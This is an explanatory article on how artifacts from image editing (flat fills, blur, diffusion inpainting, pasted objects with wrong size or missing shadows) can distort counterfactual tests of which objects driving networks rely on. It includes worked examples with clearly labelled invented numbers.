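# Editing artifacts in counterfactual tests of driving networks

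## How can editing a driving image mislead a test of what the network uses?

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, and often the car's recent motion, into a planned path, a control command or a description of the scene. Early versions mapped the view from a front-facing camera straight to a steering command. Most current ones plan a path, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example that receives one front-camera image, the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It generates a set of candidate paths, scores them and picks the best. Whatever the network does about pedestrians or red lights, it learned from data, mostly recordings of human driving, rather than from rules written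 by a programmer.

A vision-language-action model is a larger type of driving network, built on a language model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes its inputs as camera frames *I*, a motion history *e* and some text *g*. The model first writes out reasoning, for instance that it should stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then generates a path.

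Companies such as Wayve already run such learned systems on public streets, but benchmark scores don't show why a network drove well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that a network that never comes near a pedestrian because it always plans short paths can score as well as one that sees the pedestrian and yields. The two will behave differently once the scene changes. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network can score well using only the car's past motion on open-loop benchmarks, where the plan never steers a car. Builders therefore want to know which objects a network relies on, so they can find its biases before it drives in a new city. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*, list further reasons to examine a network, including liability and public trust.

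A driving model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what the network uses. Manalu and colleagues report that in 155 scenes where the reasoning generated by NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 included a move left or right, the model's path ended on the stated side in only 71, about what chance would give.

### The basic test

The usual alternative is to intervene by removing or changing one object in a driving image, running the network again and comparing the two outputs. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) describes an early version, in which deleting a pedestrian from the input changes the predicted behaviour from "Stop" to "Go". This marks the pedestrian as the cause of the stop. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea object by object to build a dataset called Counter-nuScenes. Other researchers insert a pedestrian or a stationary car on a clear road.

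A counterfactual edit changes one element of an image to see how the network's output would differ if the scene had been different. To remove an object, the researcher marks its pixels with a mask, and an inpainting tool fills the masked region with invented content that fits the surroundings. The researcher keeps everything else fixed: the other cameras, the motion history, the text and, if the network samples its path at random, the random seed. The result may be a difference in planned speed or a trajectory displacement, the distance between the paths planned from the original and edited images, averaged along the path or taken at its end.

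In this kind of test, the researcher picks an object in advance and asks how much it matters to the network's decision. In a "counterfactual explanation," as Zemni and colleagues use the term, an algorithm instead searches for a small, meaningful change that flips the decision, and the user learns from whatever the search finds. Both methods can mislead because neural networks can change their decisions in response to alterations that people cannot see. Zemni and colleagues rule out these alterations, called adversarial perturbations, as explanations because they tell a person nothing. An edit that looks flawless to the researcher may therefore still change the network's decision through invisible changes to the image.

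### Two effects in one measurement

The ideal comparison image, x*, would be a real photograph of the same scene, taken by the same camera at the same instant, without the object. If the object is a pedestrian, x* would also lack the pedestrian's shadow and would show the actual kerb or parked van behind them. The test should measure f(x*) − f(original), where f is the network's output with all inputs other than the image held fixed.

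What the researcher can compute is f(edited) − f(original). Subtracting f(x*) from this and adding it back changes nothing, and regrouping the terms gives

f(edited) − f(original) = [f(x*) − f(original)] + [f(edited) − f(x*)].

The first bracket is the **object effect**, the change in output that a real photograph of the scene without the object would cause. The second is the **editing effect**, the rest of the measured change. It comes from artifacts, which are any features of the edited image that a real photograph of the changed scene would not have. The identity holds however the network works. It also holds for insertions, where x* is a real photograph of the scene with the extra object in it.

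The object effect resembles an earlier measure for image classifiers. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept as the classifier's average output when an intervention makes the concept present, minus its average output when an intervention makes it absent. Both averages are over images from a specified generative process. The object effect is the same comparison for a single scene, with the opposite sign because the object is removed. Both definitions require images in which only the concept has changed.

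The identity holds exactly for a planned speed, and for a whole path if one path is subtracted from the other point by point. It need not hold for trajectory displacement, because displacement is a distance and has no direction. Suppose the object's absence alone would shift the path by 1.0 m and the artifacts alone would shift it by 0.3 m. The measured displacement could then be anywhere from 0.7 m, if the shifts are in opposite directions, to 1.3 m, if they are in the same direction.

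### Why x* is missing

Tests rely on edited images because the true counterfactual image, x*, is rarely available. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) states that true counterfactuals are by definition impossible to acquire, since they describe what did not happen. For street scenes that is slightly too strong in practice, because one can photograph a quiet road twice, with and without a colleague standing on it. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, call it impractical in most real settings to remove an object from a scene while keeping everything else the same. On a busy street, the other cars move between the two pictures. Yang and colleagues, who list among their limitations that their image pairs are "edited, not captured", plan to record the same scene with and without a pedestrian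 from their own vehicle. A simulator can render both versions exactly, but a network trained on real roads may behave differently on rendered images than on photographs.

A better image generator does not settle what x* would have looked like either. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that generators can reproduce the same distribution of ordinary images and still produce different counterfactual ones. In its example, an intervention makes a young man old. The true process then gives him grey hair with probability 0.4, while another generator that matches the ordinary photographs equally well never does. The same presumably applies to what lies behind a removed van, where an empty lane and a lane with a cyclist may both be plausible even though only one of them was there.

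The researcher thus measures only the sum of two unknowns, the object effect and the editing effect. If planned speed rises by 2.5 m/s, the object could account for the whole change, or the editing could. The object effect could also be +4.0 m/s and the editing effect −1.5 m/s.

### Two examples with invented numbers

The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic, and describe no real network. Speeds are in metres per second.

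| Object removed | f(original) | f(x*) | f(edited) | Measured change | Object effect | Editing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Pedestrian | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −1.5 |

Editing an object out of an image can make the object look important when the network actually ignores it. Suppose a parked car is well out of the way, and the network plans a speed of 8.0 m/s both with the car in view and on a real photograph of the empty kerb. Editing the car out leaves an artifact, perhaps a smear at the roadside, and the network slows to 6.8 m/s. A researcher who compares only the original and edited images will report that the car influences the planned speed by 1.2 m/s, when the artifact caused the difference.

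In the pedestrian example, the network does depend on the object that was removed. It plans 3.0 m/s with the pedestrian in view and would plan 7.0 m/s without, so the pedestrian slows it by 4.0 m/s. On the edited image it plans only 5.5 m/s, because artifacts left by the edit slow it by 1.5 m/s. The measured effect is therefore 2.5 m/s, which understates the pedestrian's importance. If the true effect were 1.5 m/s, the same artifacts would cancel it, and the pedestrian would seem not to matter.

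In both rows the artifact has nearly the same effect, making the network more cautious, but this inflates one result and shrinks the other. Reducing every measured effect by a fixed fraction would not correct this, because the pedestrian's figure needs to go up. Small measured responses therefore need checking as much as large ones. Much recent work on driving networks reports small responses and interprets them as a failure to attend to hazards. That interpretation may well be right, but a small response alone is not enough to establish it.

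Artifacts from crude edits can greatly change a network's output. Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph to which a classifier gives a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Greying out parts of the background, with the car still in view, lowers that to 0.003, while covering part of the car itself lowers it only to 0.391. Some of the drop from greying the background could occur because the classifier uses the surroundings, since a freight car tends to sit on rails. But the drop was smaller when Agarwal and Nguyen had an inpainting tool fill the same regions with plausible scenery, so the unnatural grey must have caused part of it.

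Early figures for inpainting are smaller. Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road and estimated the artifact's effect at 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) found that irrelevant "placebo" edits changed the answers of two general vision-language models about a tenth as much as erasing the object in question. Both are summary figures, so they don't show the editing effect in a particular image. Inpainting bare asphalt is also probably easier than reconstructing whatever was behind a person.

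### Three ways for an image to be unfamiliar

Researchers often worry that an edited image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the network was trained on, so the network's behaviour on it may not reflect its behaviour on ordinary inputs. An edited driving image can be unlike the training data in three ways, and only two of them are faults in the edit.

**Edited pixels may differ from camera pixels.** Grey patches and blurred regions differ obviously, while inpainting leaves fainter traces. Pasted-in objects are too sharp and have too little noise. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts computer-rendered pedestrians and cars into real scenes. To reduce this difference, it blurs each object slightly and adds noise matched to the surrounding image. It also checks that no pixel changes outside the object and its shadow. This ensures that any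 artifact is confined to the inserted region, but it cannot show that the network processes that region as it would a photographed pedestrian or car.

**The parts of an edited image may not fit together physically.** Each part could look real even if no real scene could have produced the whole image. Manalu and colleagues give the example of an edit that removes a car but leaves the red glare of its taillights, and they discarded image pairs with such leftovers. A network that has learned to associate red glare with a braking car ahead may still slow down after the car is removed.

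**The scene may be realistic but rare.** *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits 21 types of hazard into real street scenes, including a collapsed road surface across the lane and a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. Few networks have been trained on many of these. But a real photograph of a collapsed road would be just as unfamiliar to them, so the rarity is not an artifact by the definition above.

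The same conclusion follows from the identity. If the network behaves oddly because the scene is rare, it will behave just as oddly on x*, so the odd behavior is counted in the first bracket, the object effect, and is part of what the researcher set out to measure. A rule that discarded every unusual edited image would therefore remove images that show hazards as well as images with smears.

Hazards may be the most important scenes to include in a safety test, because results on ordinary driving can move in the opposite direction. Theodoridis and colleagues followed a vision-language-action model called ReCogDrive through three stages of training. Its score on a standard benchmark of mostly routine scenes rose steadily from 84.1 to 90.8, while the safety it gained from seeing a stationary car inserted in its path fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3 (at speeds below 20 km/h, with the car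 placed two seconds ahead). The first two stages also differ in the part of the network that produces the path, so training alone may not explain the whole decline.

Images of rare scenes are seldom free of artifacts because someone usually has to paint the hazard in. The seven planners that Luo and colleagues tested drove into the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. Those failures could come from the rarity of the hazard or from the way it was drawn. People who inspected a sample of 168 images accepted 163 of them, which is evidence of how the edits look to people but weaker evidence of how a network responds to them. Pairing each edited image with its source isolates the effect of the edit, as Luo and colleagues write, but that effect is the left-hand side of the identity and still includes both bracketed terms, so the pairing doesn't separate the two explanations.

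Researchers can sometimes test a rare situation without editing the image. Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 unedited photographs in which a nearly stationary vehicle stood 5 to 15 m ahead, and changed only the speed reported to the network, so that the car appeared to be about to hit the vehicle. They tested three networks that see a single frame, so nothing in the image contradicted the false speed. With a second or less before impact, none produced a safe plan. With 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3.0 m/s² or less would have stopped the car in time. Because the photographs were unedited, editing artifacts cannot explain these failures.

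## What traces does removing an object leave in the pixels?

A researcher who removes an object from an image has to fill the gap, because most image networks accept only a complete rectangle of pixels. Every kind of fill deletes some information and adds some. A black patch adds a shape that was never in the street. Modern inpainting adds much less inside the mask, but it often alters the rest of the image.

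### Black and grey fills

A flat fill deletes all the colour and texture inside the mask. It keeps the object's outline if the mask follows it, so a blacked-out pedestrian becomes a black shape with a head and legs. It also adds hard edges and a perfectly uniform area, which real street photographs rarely contain. Panda and colleagues note that earlier work on driving networks filled masks with black when applying attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output.

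Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black is an arbitrary fill colour, though it may seem neutral because its pixel values are zero. They measured its effect on two classifiers of similar size, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16×16 pixels and processes them as a set.

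Jain and colleagues removed these squares a few at a time, out of 196 per image, and recorded when the answer changed. For the ResNet, they painted the squares black. They removed squares in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. Salience is a rough score, from a ResNet-50, of how relevant a square is to the picture. Low-scoring squares tend to lie in the background.

The ResNet's answer flipped quickly in all three orders, even when background squares went black first, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on the animal in the picture. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the picture. With a random half of each image black, the ResNet's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling,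 depending on which squares were missing. A grid of black squares looks rather like a crossword, so "crossword puzzle" made some sense as a description of the fill.

Jain and colleagues call this **missingness bias**, meaning that the network's output changes because of what replaces the missing region, not because the region is missing. They also tried filling the region with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, all of which did about as badly.

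The choice of fill colour also affects what a researcher concludes about the network. LIME, a common attribution method, covers regions of an image in many combinations to work out which ones the network's output depends on. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions under any two colours agreed hardly more than two random rankings would.

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore dropped the tokens for the removed squares. ViT-S then mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm. Some of this stability comes from the architecture, since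 ViT-S also did much better than the ResNet when both received blackened squares, but dropping the tokens worked better still.

However, dropping tokens doesn't quite produce the comparison that a driving test needs. The ideal image x*, the real photograph without the object, shows clear road where the object was, whereas an image with missing tokens contains no information about that stretch of road. A planner could reasonably choose different speeds in the two cases.

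Jain and colleagues also retrained both classifiers on images with a random half of the squares missing. The ResNet's predictions then stayed the same under much more masking, while ViT-S behaved about as before. But retraining is a limited remedy because it changes the network that the researcher set out to examine.

Scattered squares are an extreme case, since removing a pedestrian or a car leaves one connected hole. The bias weakened but didn't disappear when Jain and colleagues used very large squares. In their test closest to object removal, they took 21,634 photographs containing people from the COCO dataset, blacked out the people except where another object overlapped them, and checked whether the network still listed the same other objects. The ResNet's list changed more than the transformer's. This result is harder to interpret than the one with background squares, because a person's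 presence is real evidence about what else is in a picture, and the two networks may use that evidence to different degrees.

In a small test on street scenes, reported in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) placed plain ovals on 179 road images, at the spot where a real object lay. They used Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, with the prompt "object on the street". It reported an object there for 175 of the white ovals and 162 of the grey ones. With the same prompt, it had found 162 of the 179 real objects. This detector would therefore usually still report an object after an obstacle was covered with a grey oval, and a planner that kept braking after such an edit could be braking for the oval.

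Mütze and colleagues suspected that sharp edges were responsible, so they also pasted snippets of road surface over the objects by hand. The snippets have edges too, but the detector reported an object in only 1 of 16 images. This suggests that the unnatural flat area is the main cause, although 16 images is a small sample.

### Blur

Blurring a region removes its fine detail but keeps its rough colours and shape, so a blurred pedestrian is still a dark upright smudge on a pale road. Jain and colleagues could often still tell what an image showed after blurring all of it, and they warn that the remaining information can influence the network. Blurring caused less missingness bias in the ResNet than flat colours did, but did not eliminate it.

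Blur therefore distorts the driving network's measured response in two ways. Part of the object remains, which tends to make the response too small, and the smooth patch is itself an artifact, which can make the response too large or too small.

### Inpainting before diffusion models

The oldest inpainting methods, such as Telea's, fill the hole by extending the surrounding colours inward from its edges. This removes the object completely but leaves a smear. The result can look acceptable on plain asphalt, and it can score well on standard measures of image similarity while doing little to help a network. *REVIVE* (2026) used Telea's method and another classical one to repair driving images from vandalised cameras. Both methods brought the images closer to the originals on two common similarity scores but only modestly increased the share of objects that a detector found. *REVIVE* tested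 repair, but this mismatch is also relevant to object removal.

Later inpainting tools were trained on many photographs to fill a hole with texture that matches its surroundings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, were among the first to test networks with such a tool. They removed one object at a time and checked how well a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, still labelled the rest of the scene. Removing a car could make the network label part of the road as sidewalk. They left out objects covering more than 30% of the image because the tool would have had to generate too much of the scene.

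Unedited images give some support to Shetty and colleagues' road result. They sorted 407 test images by whether they contained a car. The overlap between the network's road label and the true road was 0.86 in images with a car and 0.68 in images without one. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with a car and 0.40 without. Car-free images may be harder for other reasons, such as showing country lanes, so cars may not explain the whole gap. But editing can't have caused the gap, and its direction matches the result from the edited images.

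LaMa, another learned inpainter, is still widely used. Mohammad and Younis ran a detector on 100 images after LaMa filled in every labelled instance of some object, using a mask slightly wider than the object. The detector still detected the erased object in 20 of them. Leftover shadows or reflections may explain some of these detections, and so may the detector's learned associations between certain objects and certain places.

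Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that an image classifier can sometimes still name an object after LaMa has removed it. They erased the labelled objects from ImageNet's validation photographs, widening each mask to avoid a rim of leftover pixels, and ran the ConvNeXt-Base classifier on the resulting backgrounds. It still often gave the right label for classes including snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and canoe. This happened more for classes whose objects are usually small and off-centre, although the correlation was weak.

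The background cues strongly affected classification even when an object was present. Fatima and colleagues shrank each object to a sixteenth of the image area and pasted it into the centre of an inpainted background. ConvNeXt-Base classified 59.6% of the objects correctly on their own backgrounds but 20.2% on randomly chosen ones.

Whether such cues count as artifacts depends on where they come from. A photograph of a volleyball court without a ball still shows the net, and so would x*. If the classifier predicts "volleyball" there, the object effect really is small and the edit is not at fault. Similarly, a driving network may keep slowing down after a pedestrian's removal because of the zebra crossing, as it would on a real photograph of the empty crossing. But if a second, unlabelled volleyball stayed in the image, the edit would have failed to remove something it should have. Fatima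 and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled objects stayed in their images, though a check with another detector suggested that this was rare. Their accuracy figures don't distinguish scene context from leftover objects, so they show that cues survive inpainting but not how many of those cues it should have removed.

### How latent diffusion changes the whole image

Most current inpainting tools use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. The process has three steps.

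1. An encoder E compresses the image x into a small grid of numbers, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models, the grid is eight times smaller than the image in each direction, with four numbers per cell in the earlier versions. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384, or one forty-eighth as many.
2. The tool fills the masked cells with random noise, and a second network, the denoiser, removes the noise in many small steps. The surrounding cells guide it, often together with a text prompt, so that the masked cells come to describe something that fits. The cells outside the mask keep their original content.
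3. A decoder D turns the whole grid back into pixels.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, write the result as

x̃ = D(ReverseDiffusion(E(x), M)),

where M is the mask and ReverseDiffusion is the second step. The decoder produces every pixel of x̃, including those outside the mask. Even if the second step leaves the outside cells perfectly intact, those pixels come from D(E(x)), and D(E(x)) is not equal to x. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, and an autoencoder this small cannot store everything in a photograph.

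The part that it loses is mainly fine detail. Suppose the training of the autoencoder minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction. The best output for a given latent z is then the average of all the images that share that latent, E[x | z] (here E[ ] means an average, not the encoder). The variation among images splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

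The first term is the variation that remains in the reconstructions. The second is the variation among images with the same latent, which averaging removes. Camera grain falls mostly into the second term because it is random and the latent lacks the capacity to encode it. Grain is also very fine, so the reconstruction has less power than the original at high spatial frequencies, which carry edges, texture and small lettering.

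This argument assumes that the latent holds no grain and that training uses only squared error. Neither is exactly true of real autoencoders, whose training also rewards images that look right. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore measured how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 reconstructs images. The more fine detail an image contained, the worse the reconstruction was, with a correlation of 0.94 across images. Besides smoothing the images, inpainting added a faint grid-like pattern at high frequencies.

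Their dataset has 30,000 matched triplets, each containing an original photograph, the ordinary output of an inpainting tool, and a version of that output with the original background restored. Of these, 12,041 come from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. The median mask covers about 4% of the image, but 43% of the total pixel change in an inpainted image lay outside the mask, because small changes add up across the many background pixels.

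To find which step was responsible, Nebioglu and colleagues compared frequency spectra in the background only. Encoding and decoding a photograph without inpainting shifted the spectrum by 17.9 on their distance scale. Adding the denoiser, with the latent frozen, raised the shift to 18.2, and full inpainting raised it to 18.4. The autoencoder alone therefore reproduces 97.3% of the background shift. This percentage covers only pixels outside the mask, so it doesn't measure the autoencoder's share of the editing effect on a network. The content of the fill may matter far more to a planner than a slight loss of grain across the sky.

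Both kinds of trace overlap inside the mask. *DinoLizer* (2025) therefore distinguishes three types of region: untouched pixels, pixels that only passed through the autoencoder, and pixels that the model generated and then decoded.

Newer autoencoders change the background less. On one measure of leftover background change, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.41, its successor SDXL scored 2.18, and FLUX.1 Fill, which stores sixteen numbers per cell, scored 1.63. Panda and colleagues use a FLUX Fill model in the open-source alternative to their main editing pipeline. RePaint, which works directly on pixels without an autoencoder, scored zero, but it is impractical for most driving studies. Nebioglu and colleagues report that it takes about nine minutes for one 256×256 image on an older graphics card, while latent models take less than thirty seconds at higher resolution. RePaint also usually needs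 separate training for each type of picture.

### Copying the original pixels back

The background change is easy to undo, because the researcher still has the original photograph. After inpainting, one keeps the new pixels inside the mask and restores the old ones everywhere else:

x_out = M · x̃ + (1 − M) · x,

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The background shift then falls to exactly zero. Several common tools offer something close to this as an option, including the "Only masked" setting in the Stable Diffusion interface Automatic1111. Mütze and colleagues did part of it by inpainting only a 512×512 frame around the object and placing the frame back into the full image. This keeps autoencoder traces out of the rest of the scene, but not out of the frame.

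On the Cityscapes images, copying the original pixels back outside the filled region raised structural similarity to the original (1 means identical) from 0.811 to 0.918. It also reduced the difference between the spectra of real and edited images from 11.47 to 5.89, and from 23.42 to 1.94 for a set of indoor photographs. Slightly more than half of the spectral difference therefore remained in the street scenes. It can only come from the fill and its border, since the rest of each image now matches the original.

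The fill lacks camera grain, and copying the original pixels back around it may make this easier to detect. Before copying, the whole image is slightly too smooth, whereas afterwards only the fill is, so the grain changes abruptly at the edge of the mask. Blending the two across a narrow band hides the edge but alters a few real pixels. Adding artificial grain to the fill also helps, but random noise with the right statistics doesn't reproduce the fixed pattern that each camera sensor leaves.

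If the mask is too tight, copying the original pixels back outside it restores a rim of the object around the hole. It also restores anything else the tool had correctly removed there, such as the object's shadow.

General-purpose image editors need more care because they may redraw parts of the scene outside the requested edit. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) raises this problem for Nano Banana 2, a Google image model, and adds that such changes could grow with the size of the removed object. Larger objects would then seem more important than they are. The study's main finding, a gap between human and machine descriptions of scenes, persisted when it repeated the edits with a different type of inpainter. The finding is therefore unlikely to result from artifacts specific to one tool, but it could still result from traces that both tools leave.

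People are poor at spotting some of these changes. When Manalu and colleagues chose among three removal tools for driving footage, they had annotators compare original and edited frames side by side and rate, among other things, how well each tool preserved the region outside the edit. Annotators should notice a redrawn van this way, but they are much less likely to notice a slight loss of grain.

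### Do driving networks respond to these traces?

The background shift is detectable. Nebioglu and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the frequency spectrum of the background, and it separated original from inpainted images with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier, like a forgery detector, learned from examples of this difference. Driving networks aren't trained to tell real images from edited ones, so this result doesn't show that the same traces change their plans, and Nebioglu and colleagues didn't test any driving networks.

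Whether driving networks respond to camera grain has to be measured. They could plausibly ignore it, because grain is irrelevant to steering, but the ResNet in Jain and colleagues' experiment responded to black squares that were also irrelevant to its task. Most of the available measurements come from other kinds of network.

*Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) passed 1,000 chest X-rays through the Stable Diffusion 1.4 autoencoder, with no other editing. The internal features of an X-ray classifier barely changed, with an average cosine similarity before and after of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The classifier's accuracy score, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, went from 0.877 to 0.881 for fluid around the lungs but fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions. A small average change in features can hide a larger effect on particular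 findings, and a driving network might similarly miss a distant traffic light but still detect the bus in front.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) looked at what information the autoencoder removes. It trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs that had gone through an autoencoder and tested them on unprocessed ones.

| Training images | Accuracy, full images (%) | Accuracy, fine detail only (%) | Accuracy, coarse content only (%) |
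|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The classifiers lost about 14 percentage points on fine detail but only 2 to 3 overall. An editing test reverses this setup, since the network is trained on real images and tested on decoded ones. The result still shows that a network can use the lost detail, and that a network with access to the whole image does nearly as well without it.

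Encoding and decoding may distort lettering in street scenes. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a driving simulator based on a video model, encoded 248 real driving clips and decoded them with two compact decoders. The better decoder scored 0.887 on structural similarity, but only 0.333 on how closely the text in its output matched the original. These decoders are built for speed, and the larger ones in inpainting tools may do better. Even so, skipping the copying back would be risky in a test of whether a network reads road signs.

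Older work on image compression suggests that re-rendered pixels can hurt a network's performance because they differ from its training data or because they lack information it needs. *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (2020) trained a segmentation network on compressed Cityscapes images. The network did better on original test images than on compressed ones, even though the compressed ones were closer to its training data, so the missing information mattered more here than the mismatch. *GAN- vs. JPEG2000 Image Compression for Distributed Automotive Perception* (2019) found, also on Cityscapes, that the compressed images closest to the originals pixel by pixel did not give the best segmentation. Researchers therefore can't judge an edit by its similarity score alone.

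Two studies are closer to the driving case. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaced objects in scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, with regenerated versions of the same objects, then ran the detector BEVFusion on the results. In the examples shown, the detector's boxes around the untouched objects stayed almost identical, even where the edit had slightly changed how a neighbouring car looked. BEVFusion also uses laser measurements of distance, so its detections may change less than those of a network that uses only cameras.

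Mütze and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on 21 road images in which Stable Diffusion had erased the original object and painted only background. The detector reported an object in none of them, compared with 162 of 179 for the grey ovals. This is the best direct evidence that a good fill on a road doesn't look like an obstacle to a detector. But with only 21 images, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, and Mütze and colleagues had set these images aside because no object was visible in them. A detector also gives only a yes-or-no answer about each region, while a planner may change its speed by a few tenths of a metre per second without treating anything as an obstacle.

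It is hard to find published tests of a path-planning network on frames that have been encoded and decoded but not otherwise edited. Such a test would need no masks and no judgement about what lies behind an object. A researcher could pass ordinary driving frames through the autoencoder, run the planner on the original and decoded frames with everything else fixed, and measure the distance between the two paths.

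## What happens when shadows, lighting or size do not fit the edit?

A pasted-in car made entirely of real camera pixels can still be too small for its position, lit from the wrong side or missing its shadow. Researchers sometimes create such mismatches on purpose to find out which cues a network uses.

### Cars pasted in at the wrong size

In the classic experiment, described in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into street images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car. They then examined the depth maps produced by MonoDepth, a 2017 network that estimates the distance at every pixel from a single photograph. MonoDepth is old and does not plan a path, but a planner that uses one camera also has to get distances from a flat image.

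A photograph offers two main cues for the distance Z to a car. One is its size. If the car is H metres tall and appears h pixels tall, then

Z = fH/h,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. To use this, a network must recognise the object and have learned how tall such objects are. The other cue is the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is Y metres above a flat road and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, then

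Z = fY/y.

This works for any object on the road, but only if the network uses the correct camera height and tilt. In a first version of their paper, van Dijk and de Croon measured y from the centre of the image, which gives the right distance only when the horizon is at the centre. The published formula subtracts the horizon's position from y.

Suppose f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 m up, and a car 1.5 m tall stands 14 m away. The car appears 75 pixels tall and touches the road 80 pixels below the horizon. If someone halves the car's height in the image but leaves its wheels in place, the size formula gives a distance of 28 m, while the ground-contact formula still gives 14 m.

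In ordinary photographs the two formulas agree, so you can't tell from a good test score which cue a network uses. Van Dijk and de Croon separated the cues with three sets of images. They cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted each into a suitable free spot, such as an empty lane to the left. They then simulated moving it away, up to three times its original distance.

| Image set | Size of the car | Ground contact | MonoDepth's estimated distance |
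|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Shrinks | Moves towards the horizon | Close to correct |
| Position only | Stays the same | Moves towards the horizon | Slightly too far, with more scatter |
| Size only | Shrinks | Stays the same | Does not change |

MonoDepth did not use the car's size to estimate distance. All three sets contain pasted cars, so pasting itself can't explain the difference between them, and MonoDepth still worked on the pasted cars in the control set. Three other depth networks from the same period also gave constant estimates when only the size changed. One of them overestimated distances even in the control set, so its result is harder to interpret.

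The size-only images are physically possible, since they could show a half-size car at the original distance. In that case, MonoDepth's answer is correct, but a researcher who meant the images to show a normal car further away would wrongly conclude that the network misjudges distant cars.

For a network that relies on ground contact, an inserted object has to touch the road at exactly the right height in the image. Moving the contact point by one pixel changes the distance by about Z²/(fY), according to the second formula. With the numbers above, the change is 0.2 m for a car 14 m away and 1.4 m for one 40 m away. The horizon also moves as the recording car pitches on its suspension, by up to about 10 pixels either way in KITTI. Van Dijk and de Croon assumed a constant horizon when they placed their cars. At 40 m, a 10-pixel error would put the car at 29 m or 62 m. MonoDepth corrected for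 only part of this movement, as its depth maps of unedited images reflected about 60% of the horizon's true shift.

### The fridge, the dog and the missing shadow

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth did not reliably detect them, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. This happened even though a network that judges distance by ground contact should cope with anything that stands on the road, since it doesn't need to know what the object is. After the researchers drew a black shadow under each, both appeared in the depth map, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its two doors.

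The missing shadow was an artifact, because the fridge in x*, the real photograph that the edit is supposed to imitate, would darken the ground at its base. A tester who stopped after the first picture would have wrongly concluded that MonoDepth can't detect fridges. In terms of the identity, the measured change was roughly zero because the editing effect cancelled the object effect.

The missing shadow also revealed that MonoDepth finds obstacles largely by a dark region at the bottom. Van Dijk and de Croon found such a shadow under almost every car in the KITTI images, so it was a reliable cue in training. Relying on it could matter on a real road, for instance if a pale object has little shadow under it.

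So the same picture is bad evidence about whether the network sees fridges and good evidence about what it uses to see them. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the shadow separately from the object, which takes four images: the empty road, the object alone, the shadow alone, and the object with its shadow. If d is the estimated distance at that spot, the quantity to compute is

d(object and shadow) − d(object) − d(shadow) + d(empty road).

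Suppose the network estimates 30 m for the empty road, 30 m for the fridge alone and 12 m for the fridge with its shadow. If the shadow alone also gives 12 m, the result is zero, and the network is reacting to the shadow, not the fridge. If the shadow alone gives 30 m, the result is −18 m, and the network reacts only when both are present. If the fridge alone had already given 12 m, leaving out the shadow would not have changed the estimate.

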